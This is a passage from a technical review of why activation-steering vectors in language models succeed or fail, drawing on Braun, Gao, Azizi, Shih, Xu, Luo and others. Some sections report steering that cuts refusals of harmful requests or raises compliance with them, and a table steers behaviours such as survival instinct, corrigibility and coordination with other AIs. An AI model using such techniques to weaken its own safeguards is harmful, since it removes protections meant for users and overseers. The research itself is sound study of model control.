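Braun and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement on 36 behaviour datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. They define directional agreement as the average cosine between the training differences and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the six datasets that steered worst, many training differences were nearly perpendicular to the vector, and about half of the inputs moved the wrong way, which is no better than chance. In the six that steered best, between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt format used to build the vector.

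Braun's thesis divides the length of each difference by the length of the steering vector, a ratio that would be 1 if all the differences were identical. The ratio averaged about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. If the differences in a dataset are equally long, these ratios correspond to average pairwise cosines of about 0.25 and at most 0.06. The figure of 0.09 is therefore realistic, and even the best steering vectors are averages of differences that agree only moderately. The lengths of the differences varied little within a dataset, so Braun blames inconsistency in their direction rather than their size.

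The other predictor is separability, which measures how far apart the activations with and without the behaviour lie along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues project both groups onto the line through their means and compute

d′ = (distance between the two means) / (typical standard deviation within a group).

d′ is the distance between the two groups' mean activations divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the means are −1 and +1 and the standard deviation is 0.4, d′ is 5, and fewer than 1 per cent of normally distributed activations fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and 31 per cent do. A fixed shift moves nearly every activation across the midpoint in the first case but leaves many on the wrong side in the second. Steering was also stronger and more reliable on datasets with a higher d′.

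Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from how researchers build the vector. When differences cancel, their average is shorter, and Braun and colleagues added it at a strength of 1 without restoring its length. A vector half as long has roughly half the effect, even if its direction is perfect. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar dependence in other models, where making the vectors equally long removed much of the difference in their effects. Shortening a vector does not reverse the sign of its effect, so the correlation between agreement and the share of anti-steerable inputs is more informative.

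Both correlations compare whole datasets, but the averaging account predicts that the individual inputs that move backwards are those whose own differences point away from the vector. A correlation across 36 datasets cannot confirm this, because datasets with low agreement may differ from the others in many other ways.

Braun also trained linear classifiers on the activations and found that even the least steerable datasets separated with little or no overlap along a classifier's direction. This is weak evidence that a good direction exists and that averaging misses it, because he trained and tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations. A flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

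Separation does not always predict successful steering. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), Bas and Novak found across 50 behaviours that the size of the gap between the two group means was unrelated to the level of the trait in steered text. This does not directly contradict Braun and colleagues, because Bas and Novak did not divide the gap by the spread within each group, and they scored the final level of each trait rather than the change that steering produced. Still, their result means that a long steering vector does not guarantee good control over ordinary text.

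### More pairs and other prompts

If noise were the main problem, more training pairs would solve it. By the formula above, if the average pairwise cosine is 0.09, a vector averaged over 250 pairs should have a cosine of about 0.98 with the average of infinitely many pairs, an angle of about 11°. With only 20 pairs, the cosine falls to 0.81, an angle of about 35°.

Braun's convergence analysis is consistent with this. He built vectors from random subsets of 500 pairs and compared them with the vector from all 500. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly inflated because each subset is part of the full set it is compared with. The least steerable datasets converged more slowly, as expected when the differences point in different directions. Sampling noise is a poor explanation for these results, because an error of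 about 11° cannot account for a third of inputs shifting in the opposite direction to the one intended.

If all the training pairs share an error, adding more pairs of the same kind cannot correct it, but changing the pairs might. Comparing the seven prompt formats tests this. The formats differ in whether the prompt includes an answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors built for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no format steered clearly better than the others, and each one pushed between 29 and 43 per cent of inputs the wrong way. Datasets that steered well with one format usually steered well with the rest. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data probably cannot fix unreliable steering.

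Two vectors can be nearly perpendicular and still share a useful component. If each has a cosine of 0.3 with the ideal direction and their remaining components are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Very different vectors from different formats could therefore perform similarly because each poorly captures the same stable direction.

Braun's results also cast doubt on low agreement between differences as the cause of failure. Formats with an instruction but no answer letter gave very consistent differences. On most datasets, a vector computed from only 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector computed from all the pairs. If low agreement caused the failures, these formats should have steered more reliably, but they did not. The differences are probably consistent because the positive prompts for a dataset share an instruction encouraging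 the behaviour and the negative prompts share one discouraging it. These instructions would make the differences similar whether or not the behaviour itself contributes a consistent direction.

The formats also pushed different inputs backwards. Their effects on individual inputs were only weakly correlated, and the effects of the format with five examples alone correlated negatively with those of many of the others. So an input is anti-steerable only with respect to a particular vector, and another vector for the same behaviour may move it the right way.

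Braun acknowledges that his evidence is correlational. He suggests that high agreement and reliable steering may both result from a coherent linear representation. Proving this would require an experiment that changes the representation itself, which he considers infeasible for now.

### Training pairs that contrast the wrong thing

Differences can show low agreement even when the model encodes the behaviour identically in every input, because the answer letters also differ within each pair. Suppose that the behaviour contributes 0.3 to the first entry of every difference and the letters contribute +0.954 or −0.954 to the second, so that each difference has length 1. Two differences with the same letter order have a cosine of 1, and two with opposite orders have a cosine of −0.82. If the researchers balance the letter orders, the average cosine is 0.09.

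This is the same figure as before, but here the steering vector is (0.3, 0), which points exactly along the behaviour. The measured disagreement comes entirely from the letters. It makes the vector short compared with the individual differences and lowers directional agreement, but it is not evidence about how the model represents the behaviour.

The letters cancel because the researchers knew to balance them, but other contrasts do not. If answers that show a behaviour also tend to be longer, more confident or more agreeable, the average retains those properties, and steering may fail on inputs where they don't accompany the behaviour as usual. Braun and colleagues allow for this possibility, writing that the training data may fail to produce differences with a coherent direction even if the behaviour has one.

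*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis: We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts* takes the objection further. It examines vectors averaged from 80 differences between correct and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The separation between "answer basins" affected both a vector's length and how consistent the differences behind it were. On new questions, alignment with those basins predicted which answer gained more from steering, and the effect could reverse. In that account, agreement in direction among the differences measures how the model organises answers, so it would predict steering success even if the vector captured no general concept.

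### Overlapping concepts

Even a perfectly estimated vector may move more than one concept. Activations with 4,096 entries have room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and language models probably represent many more concepts than that, so some directions must overlap. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues propose that steering is unstable because of this overlap.

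In this account, the central axis for a single input is the difference between the input's activation and the activation of a fluent output that expresses the target concept. This difference is the sum of the contributions of the target concept and all other concepts. For example, if the target concept contributes (0.6, 0.5) and the others contribute (0.4, −0.5), the second entries cancel and the axis is (1, 0). Steering along the axis preserves this balance, so the text expresses the concept and stays coherent.

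A steering vector averaged over many inputs will point partly away from this input's axis. For example, the vectors (0.5, 0.7) and (0.5, −0.7) both have a cosine of 0.58 with the axis. The dot product with the target's contribution, (0.6, 0.5), is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 for the first vector and −0.05 for the second. The first vector therefore promotes the target concept while the second slightly suppresses it, even though both are equally well aligned with the axis.

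In the full version, the part of the vector off the axis lies in a plane perpendicular to it, and the axis and plane together form the cylinder. Some directions in this plane favour the target concept over its competitors, and Gao and colleagues call these the sensitive sector. A vector that points into this sector brings out the concept at low strength, while one that points elsewhere delays or suppresses it.

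The axis and the steering vector are enough to calculate how far the vector deviates from the axis, but not whether it deviates into the sensitive sector. The same axis (1, 0) could also be the sum of (0.3, 0.25) from the target and (0.7, −0.25) from the other concepts. Gao and colleagues prove that with more concepts than dimensions, the sum never determines its parts.

To explain why one vector succeeds on one input and backfires on another, the overlap hypothesis needs the further assumption that the target concept appears only when it outweighs its competitors, whose strength differs between inputs. Without this assumption, a model that reads fixed directions linearly would respond to the vector in the same way on every input. Because the assumption is about how the model responds to an activation, the hypothesis is closer to the idea that later layers respond differently than to the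 idea that the encoding differs.

Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. To map the cylinder for a single input, they optimised vectors with 20 maximum lengths to make the model produce a target sentence. They used the main direction of variation among these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane. At each point they measured the loss, which is low when the target sentence is likely. Low-loss and high-loss regions kept roughly the same positions around the axis as steering strength increased. This fits the hypothesis, but nearly any smooth loss decreases on one side and increases on the other, so the pattern is not specific to cylinders.

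They also shrank the off-axis part of ordinary steering vectors. As Gao and colleagues had predicted, both the target concept and incoherent text then appeared only at higher strengths. However, shrinking part of a vector shortens the whole vector, and a shorter vector would have the same two effects even if there were no cylinder.

Gao and colleagues' comparison between inputs is more direct evidence. For each input, they recorded the steering strength at which a judge model first detected the concept. If an input's own difference vector determined its response, inputs with similar differences should need similar strengths. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. They interpret this as evidence that nobody can infer the sensitive sector from the difference vector. It also counts against the simple averaging account, in which the input's own difference is what matters. The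 evidence is not strong, because the recorded strength is a crude measure, and noise in it would hide a modest correlation.

### Directions that later layers amplify

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) directly examine how the later layers respond to steering. They measure a steering vector's success by the probability of one token that would begin the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment or "I" for a refusal that starts "I can't". The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the steering vector's entries. It describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the vector changes.

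The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. A small step of length s along one of them changes the loss by

gs + ½λs²,

where g is the slope in that direction and λ is the eigenvalue. For a step of 0.2, an eigenvalue of 100 adds 2 to the loss and an eigenvalue of 0.1 adds 0.002. Azizi and colleagues call directions with large eigenvalues sharp and directions with small ones flat. They examined four tasks in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at three layers each. In these 36 conditions, the largest eigenvalue was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest.

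They argue that later layers amplify sharp directions by amounts that vary erratically from input to input, which would explain anti-steerable inputs. Their mathematics supports only part of this argument. The main term of the Hessian averages the squares of the logits' sensitivities, so sensitivities of +3 on two inputs give the same average as +3 on one and −3 on the other. A sharp direction therefore has a large effect, which may or may not be consistent across inputs.

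The experimental evidence that sharp directions are harmful is also hard to interpret. Azizi and colleagues took the part of each difference-of-means vector that lay in the 15 sharpest directions and rescaled it to full length. Steering with it failed on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the condition. But steering in random directions failed on 60 to 86 per cent in most conditions, when it should fail only about half the time. Their definition counts an input as a failure if the undesired token ends up more likely than the desired one. It does not subtract the unsteered value, so many of these inputs may have failed before any steering.

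On this score, ordinary difference-of-means vectors had the wrong sign in most layers on three of the four tasks: sycophancy in all three models, refusal in Qwen and Llama, and toxicity in Llama. The average scores reported as examples are small (−0.028, −0.010 and −0.006 on a scale from −1 to 1). Keeping only the flat part of the vector raised them to +0.317, +0.390 and +0.013.

The failures look more serious in free text. At a strength of 5, vectors meant to strengthen refusal reduced refusals of harmful requests from 78 per cent to as little as 36 per cent in Qwen, and from 62 to as little as 24 per cent in Llama. This looks more like the result of an excessive push than a wrong sign, because at layer 10 of Qwen the original vector and its reverse both lowered refusals, to 44 and 68 per cent respectively. At lower strengths, steering at this layer worked in the intended direction. Adding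 the vector at a strength of 1 raised refusals of harmless requests from 4 to 16 per cent, and subtracting it at a strength of 3 cut refusals of harmful ones from 94 to 24 per cent.

Removing the sharp part of the vector made steering work better in all 25 conditions that Azizi and colleagues tested with generated text. The sharp part accounts for only 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length, so removing it turns the vector by at most 13°. Refusal rates rose to between 88 and 98 per cent in Qwen and between 74 and 76 per cent in Llama. In one Mistral condition, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. Sycophancy scores improved less, by 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a larger rerun.

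A small rotation can thus greatly change a vector's effect, so the cosine between two vectors is a poor guide to how similarly they steer. The cleaned vector is still a single fixed vector, so some of the unreliability must come from the particular vector that averaging produces. This contradicts the view of Gao and colleagues, who attribute the unreliability to the geometry of representations rather than to imperfect vectors.

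Noise may matter more here than in Braun's experiments, because Azizi and colleagues built each vector from only 20 pairs. By the earlier arithmetic, such a vector could easily be 35° from the true average. Removing the sharp part would then help by deleting noise in the directions where the model is most sensitive to it. Azizi and colleagues instead favour the explanation that sharp directions carry surface features, such as wording and response format, which can correlate with the behaviour in the wrong direction. The training pairs would then be confounded. Repeating the experiment with hundreds of pairs, and with pairs matched for wording and format, would help distinguish the two explanations.

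### Steering that adapts to the input

If fixed vectors fail because the right direction varies, a method that chooses a direction for each input should do better, especially on behaviours with low directional agreement. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method. It keeps the individual training activations instead of reducing them to two averages, and moves the current activation towards those with the target behaviour and away from those without it. A function called a kernel sets how much each training activation counts, usually giving more weight to nearby ones. With the simplest kernel, which ignores distance, the method reduces to an ordinary difference of means.

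Suppose activations without the behaviour cluster around 0 on a line, and those with it cluster around −3 and +3. The difference of means is zero, so adding it as a fixed steering vector has no effect. The kernel method moves an activation at 0.5 towards +3 and one at −0.5 towards −3.

Abdullaev and colleagues compared the two approaches on two-option questions about six behaviours, with a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour being tested. They chose the layer, strength and kernel on 50 questions and tested on another 50. The table gives the average probability of the target answer as a percentage.

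| Behaviour | Mistral 7B, fixed | Mistral 7B, kernel | Gemma 2 9B, fixed | Gemma 2 9B, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 53.9 | 70.8 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| Corrigibility | 80.1 | 92.9 | 71.0 | 84.9 |
| Hallucination | 69.4 | 85.9 | 93.3 | 97.1 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 43.8 | 83.9 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| Survival instinct | 71.4 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Sycophancy | 79.3 | 80.3 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
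| Average | 66.3 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 83.9 |

The kernel method gained 15 points on average in Mistral but only 3 in Gemma. It gained most on the preference for immediate reward in Mistral, where the fixed vector did worst. This is consistent with the fixed vector averaging over conflicting directions, but a weak baseline also leaves more room for improvement. In Mistral, neither method moved sycophancy much from its unsteered level of 78.4 per cent.

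Some of the gain may come from the extra choices the kernel method allows. With the standard kernel alone, the average in Mistral was 70.5 per cent, so most of the improvement there depended on trying several kernels. Adapting to the input is evidently not enough by itself. Another adaptive method, which groups activations into clusters, scored 84.4 per cent in Gemma, the best of all the methods, but 65.8 per cent in Mistral, slightly worse than the fixed vector.

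The same method also made Qwen2.5 7B (96 against 91 per cent) and Gemma 2 9B (86 against 76 per cent) comply with harmful requests more often than a fixed vector did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods tied at 94 per cent. None of these comparisons relates the gains to directional agreement, and the averages do not show how many inputs are still steered the wrong way.

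## Activations unlike any the model was trained on

Even when a steering vector points in the right direction for an input, it can produce an activation that no training text produced. Later layers learned to process only the activations that earlier layers passed to them. Many papers therefore explain failed steering by saying that it pushes activations outside the range seen in training and that the network is unreliable there. If this is right, the third premise, that later layers treat a shifted activation as a natural one, is false. Whether either claim holds depends on what "outside the range" means, and papers on steering use at least three meanings.

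### Unreachable, rare and oversized

An activation is unreachable if no prompt produces exactly that vector. It is rare if natural activations seldom fall near it. A shift is oversized if it is much longer than the change in activations when the unsteered model switches between the two behaviours.

Suppose activations have two entries, with standard deviations across prompts of 10 and 0.1, and rewording a prompt from rude to polite changes the first entry by 0.5. Adding (5, 0) is oversized, at ten times that natural change, but it usually lands among other natural activations because it moves the first entry by only half a standard deviation. Adding (0, 0.4) is smaller than the natural change, but it moves the second entry by four standard deviations, to where natural activations are rare. Prompts produce only isolated points, so almost certainly no prompt produces either result exactly.

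A straight path that cuts across a curve, like those Wurgaft and colleagues tested between weekdays, can reach rare activations without being oversized.

### No prompt produces a steered activation

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation has zero probability of equalling the natural activation of any other prompt, at any token. "Non-surjective" means that the function from prompts to activations does not reach every point in activation space. The theorem covers difference-of-means vectors built from at least two examples with the behaviour and two without.

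The theorem makes three assumptions. The nonlinear function inside each layer must be analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. GELU and tanh qualify, but ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero. Training must also have started from random weights and lasted a finite number of steps. The probability is taken over the random choice of starting weights, so exceptional models could exist, but the chance that training produces one is zero.

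The proof uses the squared distance between the steered activation of one prompt and the natural activation of another. This distance is an analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. There are countably many pairs of prompts, and countably many sets with no volume still have no volume when combined. Someone could choose a vector that makes the steered activation equal another prompt's activation at one token, but a further theorem shows that the two would almost surely differ at the next token.

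This result is weaker than it sounds because it rules out only exact matches between steered and natural activations, not close ones. It would hold even for a steering strength of one billionth, which has no visible effect on the output. It also applies whether steering succeeds or fails, so it cannot explain why some attempts fail. The result does not strictly cover real computers, which store numbers with limited precision, although Mishra and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

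Their experiments do measure distance. They steered three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, then tried to recover the prompt from the activations by testing every vocabulary token at each position. This method recovered the prompts exactly from natural activations. With steered activations, no token produced a match even at the first position, and the closest was far from matching. Yet the closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. Steering had moved the activations away from their natural values without bringing them near those of a different prompt.

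### An edit that later layers use correctly

Testing whether later layers process an altered activation as they would a natural one requires a task where the correct response to the alteration is known. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) created such a task in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to track a sequence of moves through eight states and write the state after each move. Each state has a visible part, which does not depend on the order of the moves, and a hidden bit, which does, so the model has to update the bit step by step.

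The researchers edited the layer 12 activation at the token recording the current hidden bit. They added the difference between the mean activations for the two values of the bit, keeping only the part in a 16-dimensional subspace they call a register. They left the written token unchanged. If the text shows a 1 and the edit changes the register to 0, a model that computes from the register should give 1 after a move that flips the bit and 0 after a move that preserves it.

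Qwen's next bit matched the edited state in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another. Edits of the same dimension in a random subspace, or outside the register, produced a match in about 2 per cent of cases. Changing the next move changed the answer accordingly, so the edit supplied a state rather than just favouring one answer. Mistral 7B gave similar results, at 93 and 94 per cent. When Qwen wrote the rest of the sequence itself, its final answer followed the edited state in 72 and 85 per cent of cases.

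The register edit adds a difference of means to the residual stream, so adding a vector can satisfy the third premise. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers knew each input's current state and chose the edit's direction accordingly. The model had also learned to write out every state, and the same edit had no effect beyond chance in models that had not learned this.

Shih and colleagues then steered the same model with a function vector, built from the average outputs of the attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that most promote a task. Under the first set of rules, this produced the target state in 64 per cent of new examples, not far below the register edit. But the shift was 2.2 times as long as the register edit and had a cosine of only 0.25 with it, and at most 13 per cent of the shift's squared length lay inside the register.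 Two interventions can therefore produce similar answers while changing the activation in very different ways.

### Steering that works only at many times the natural size

Shih and colleagues next tested function vectors on two ordinary tasks, converting verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5 7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a query. A shuffled version paired the same words with the wrong answers, which obscured the task. The researchers tried to make the model answer the shuffled prompt's query correctly by changing the activation at the prompt's last token.

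They measured how much each intervention raised the log probability of the correct answer relative to an incorrect one. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and again at every later layer. This produced the correct answer on all 64 test prompts in both models. The table gives the other effects as fractions of this reference effect.

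| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5 7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector cut to the natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct prompt's activation, at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Prompt's own natural change, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
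| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural length is the distance between the activations of the shuffled and correct prompts at the chosen layer. The function vectors were 77 times this length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At full length they achieved 54 per cent of the reference effect in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama, but at the natural length they had almost no effect. In these two settings, steering worked only when the shift was oversized, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the usual argument.

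The ratios of 77 and 26 may exaggerate how unnatural the shifts were. The function vectors came from attention heads at layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, but the researchers added them at layers 7 and 8. At those early layers, the last token may have gathered little information about the task, which would make the natural change small. This could also explain why inserting the correct prompt's activation at one layer failed, since later layers would still attend to the earlier tokens of the shuffled prompt. Shih and colleagues also chose settings where steering already worked, and their score does not measure the fluency of longer text.

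The last four rows of the table test whether any push of the same length would work. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task clearly helped. In Qwen, the function vector for a different task worked slightly better than the one for the right task, and a random direction also had some effect. Some of the apparent control over a specific task in Qwen may therefore be a general response to large pushes.

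Another experiment tested whether the model converts the added vector into a lasting state of its own. The researchers added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had already converted the vector into such a state, its effect should survive the subtraction. For all 14 vectors tested, across four tasks, the task-specific effect vanished unless the researchers delayed the subtraction until late in the network (layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama).

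So the added vector apparently has to remain in the residual stream for most of the computation. But later layers may already have cancelled part of the vector. Subtracting all of it would then leave a push in the opposite direction, which could hide a lasting effect.

### Small pushes that have no effect

Earlier work on small disturbances suggests one reason why a natural-sized push can do nothing, which is that it may stay within a region of activations where the output barely changes. In the experiments in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's, just after the first layer, barely changed the output over most of the path, then changed it sharply at a boundary. A path typically crossed one such boundary. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training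 and in larger models.

In a stable region, steering has almost no effect until the push is strong enough to cross the region's boundary. If the boundary is 3 units away, pushes of 1 and 2 units do almost nothing, and a push of 4 changes the output abruptly. A researcher who tried only the weaker pushes would conclude that the vector does not work.

A follow-up, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), measures the same resistance by rotating activations at layer 2 without changing their length, so the flat response does not depend on normalization. The resistance is stronger when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' weekday experiments, where the output moved in steps after an intervention at layer 2 but smoothly after one at layer 28.

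Stable regions explain failures less convincingly in the middle layers, where most steering takes place. There, the log odds between two chosen answers usually shift even at low strengths, roughly in proportion to α. This is compatible with stable regions, because the log odds can shift steadily while the model's most likely words stay the same. But stable regions do not explain an input on which even the log odds do not move.

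### Why strong pushes damage the text

Strong pushes cause the opposite problem, and *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for it. The paper separates a model's preference between two answers from its utility, which is its ability to give a sensible answer of either kind. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.03 to a positive restaurant review and 0.01 to a matching negative one. The odds favour the positive review 3 to 1, and the total probability of 0.04 measures utility. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.003 and 0.0003, the odds rise to 10 to 1 but the total falls to 0.0033. The model now prefers the positive review more strongly but is much less likely to write either.

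Their explanation is that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from the activation manifold. They represent this reliability by a validity factor,

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p),

where α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the manifold, L sets how quickly validity falls as α moves away from α₀, and p sets how steep the later decline is. Positive and negative α have separate values of α₀, L and p. Utility, measured in log odds, is a constant multiple of D plus an offset. Preference also includes the direct effect of steering,

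preference = (kα + c)D(α) + b,

where k is the gain per unit of strength, and c and b are constants.

For example, let α₀ = 0, L = 16, p = 1, k = 1 and c = b = 0. At a strength of 1, validity and preference are both 0.94, almost the same as without decay. At 4, validity is 0.5 and preference reaches its maximum of 2. At 8, validity is 0.2 and preference has fallen to 1.6. With p = 0.5, preference would level off instead of falling. The formula can therefore describe both the traits that faded at high strength in Bas and Novak's tests and those that did not.

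Across two models, three sets of tasks and several ways of building the intervention, the fitted curves accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in most settings. But the full preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, so it can fit many shapes. More importantly, Xu and colleagues inferred the loss of validity from the outputs and did not measure distance from the manifold of natural activations. Their results show how preference and utility change with steering strength, but do not establish that this distance is the cause.

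*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes a similar threshold. Text stayed fluent until the steering strength reached about 40 per cent of the range tested, where the target concept appeared most often, and collapsed beyond that. This is consistent with a validity factor that stays near 1 before dropping, but this paper too measured only the output.

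The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues produces similar damage without any manifold. Each unit of steering strength adds a fixed amount to each token's score. This amount is the token's average log probability in the examples with the target concept, minus its average in the examples without it. Suppose the next token is "the" with a probability of 90 per cent, "happy" with 9 per cent and "ecstatic" with 1 per cent, and each unit of steering adds 0, 1 and 2 to their respective scores. At a strength of 2, the probability of "happy" rises to about 32 per cent. At 5, it falls to about 6 per cent, and "ecstatic" reaches 94 per cent. The text would become one word repeated, even though later processing is exactly linear and no activation is harder to decode than any other.

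The theory also explains why the average prediction error grows with the square of α near zero. The growth is proportional to the variance of these added amounts among the tokens the model would be likely to produce without steering, because unequal amounts change the tokens' relative probabilities. If steering added the same amount to every plausible token, those relative probabilities would stay the same and the text would not get worse.

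Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, at extreme steering strengths, a real transformer's output no longer depends on the prompt. The added vector becomes so long that, after normalization, nothing else in the activation matters. In tests on eleven models, prediction error rose with the square of the steering strength α near zero and then levelled off, which matches the theory. Steering toward joy at a strength of 200 produced output that was useless as text but still expressed the concept, with "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens.

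### The same distance can do different amounts of damage

Even if damage depended only on distance from natural activations, two shifts of equal length from the same starting point could do different amounts of damage, because one might run along the manifold of natural activations and the other away from it. The length of a shift is therefore a poor measure of how unnatural the resulting activation is. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites an experiment in which Gurnee replaced early activations with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect reconstructions of them. This changed the model's predictions more than substituting random vectors at the same distance from the original did. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the reconstruction errors were much less unusual when compared with disturbances more realistic than random ones.

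In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a larger model, Qwen 3.5 35B, as it acted as an agent in 50 scenarios where it could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. Shifting activations by 12.8 times their root mean square along a vector for eagerness to use tools left the model coherent in 74 per cent of scenarios. A smaller shift, 10.2 times the root mean square, along a vector for deference to the user made the output collapse in every scenario.

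These two vectors acted at different layers, which confounds the comparison. The tool-use vector is better compared with the vector for willingness to take risks, because both acted at layer 21 and had nearly the same length (23.8 and 22.5). The tool-use vector made the model act more on its own, whereas the risk vector suppressed its requests for help without replacing them with other actions.

Yap counts an agent as coherent if it makes at least one tool call. This favours a vector that encourages tool calls, and even the unsteered model met this standard in only 62 per cent of scenarios. The shifts, which are given as multiples of the activation's root mean square, may also be less extreme than they sound. If the root mean square is taken over single entries, as is usual, an activation with 2,048 entries is about 45 times as long as its root mean square. A shift of 12.8 times the root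 mean square would then be only 28 per cent as long as the activation.

The unsteered model made no tool calls in 38 per cent of scenarios. Adding the tool-use vector at a strength of 2 raised this to 58 per cent, but at a strength of 3 it was only 26 per cent. This apparent improvement is hard to reconcile with activations steadily losing validity as the strength increases. The result is only suggestive, since there were 50 scenarios and the measure is crude, but it is a reason to test several strengths before concluding that a vector has pushed the activation too far.

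Music generation provides a different kind of counterexample. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) steered attributes such as tempo, mood and the presence of a piano. They limited the steering strength so that the music changed no more than it would with a different prompt. Within this limit, automatic quality scores hardly differed between methods, ranging from 6.69 to 6.80, with a difference of means scoring 6.79. In a listening study with 32 people, the methods also differed less in sound quality than in how well they introduced the attribute without disrupting the music.

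These steered activations would almost certainly be unreachable too, by the reasoning behind Mishra and colleagues' theorem, so the result supports the view that unreachability does little harm. The result is weaker evidence about the effects of rare activations, because Staniszewski and colleagues deliberately avoided large changes. Their models also generate music by removing noise in many steps, which may give them more chances to correct errors than a language model has.

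### Moving steered activations back towards natural ones

The best test of the argument is to keep the steering vector, move the steered activation closer to natural ones, and see whether the text improves. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, using a diffusion model, the type of network many image generators use. They added noise to a billion activations that Llama models had produced on web text, and trained the diffusion model to remove the noise. To do this well, it had to learn which activations are common and which are rare.

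Luo and colleagues mix the steered activation with an equal share of random noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. Suppose natural activations vary widely in their first entry but always have a second entry near 0, and steering has produced (3, 4). The diffusion model removes most of the 4 as noise, because its training data had no second entries that large, and keeps most of the 3, which is common in natural activations. If the first entry carries the concept and the second only disrupts later layers, the text should become more fluent and still express the concept.

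The correction worked for three kinds of steering vector: 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder in Llama 8B, vectors for three personality traits in the instruction-tuned version of that model, and a difference of means for positive sentiment in Llama 1B. In each case, the text expressed more of the target concept at the same fluency. For one trait, steering at a strength of 3 with the correction produced text as fluent as steering at a strength of 2 without it.

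The correction can't work merely by weakening the push, because weaker steering makes text more fluent but expresses less of the concept, and here the text expressed more of the concept at equal fluency. Luo and colleagues also found that diffusion models trained with more computing power, which represent natural activations more accurately, improved sentiment steering more. Both results support the claim that rare activations cause some of the damage. Almost certainly, no prompt could produce the corrected activation either, so whether a prompt can produce an activation is not what matters here.

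The correction does not restore normal text. In the example with equal fluency, both versions scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency. The correction is most useful when the added vector is longer than a typical activation, so its results explain less about failures at moderate strength. It also processes each token separately and loses some information about the prompt, because the diffusion model receives only the noisy version of the activation. On ordinary unsteered text, passing activations through the same process raised the base model's average prediction error by 0.05.

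*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports a similar benefit from changing the language model itself. Each layer of its model keeps only the strongest features of a sparse code, so later layers can discard unnatural parts of a steered activation. As steering strength increased, the model's fluency fell more slowly than an ordinary transformer's, and its highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary transformer. However, other differences between the two architectures may explain these results.

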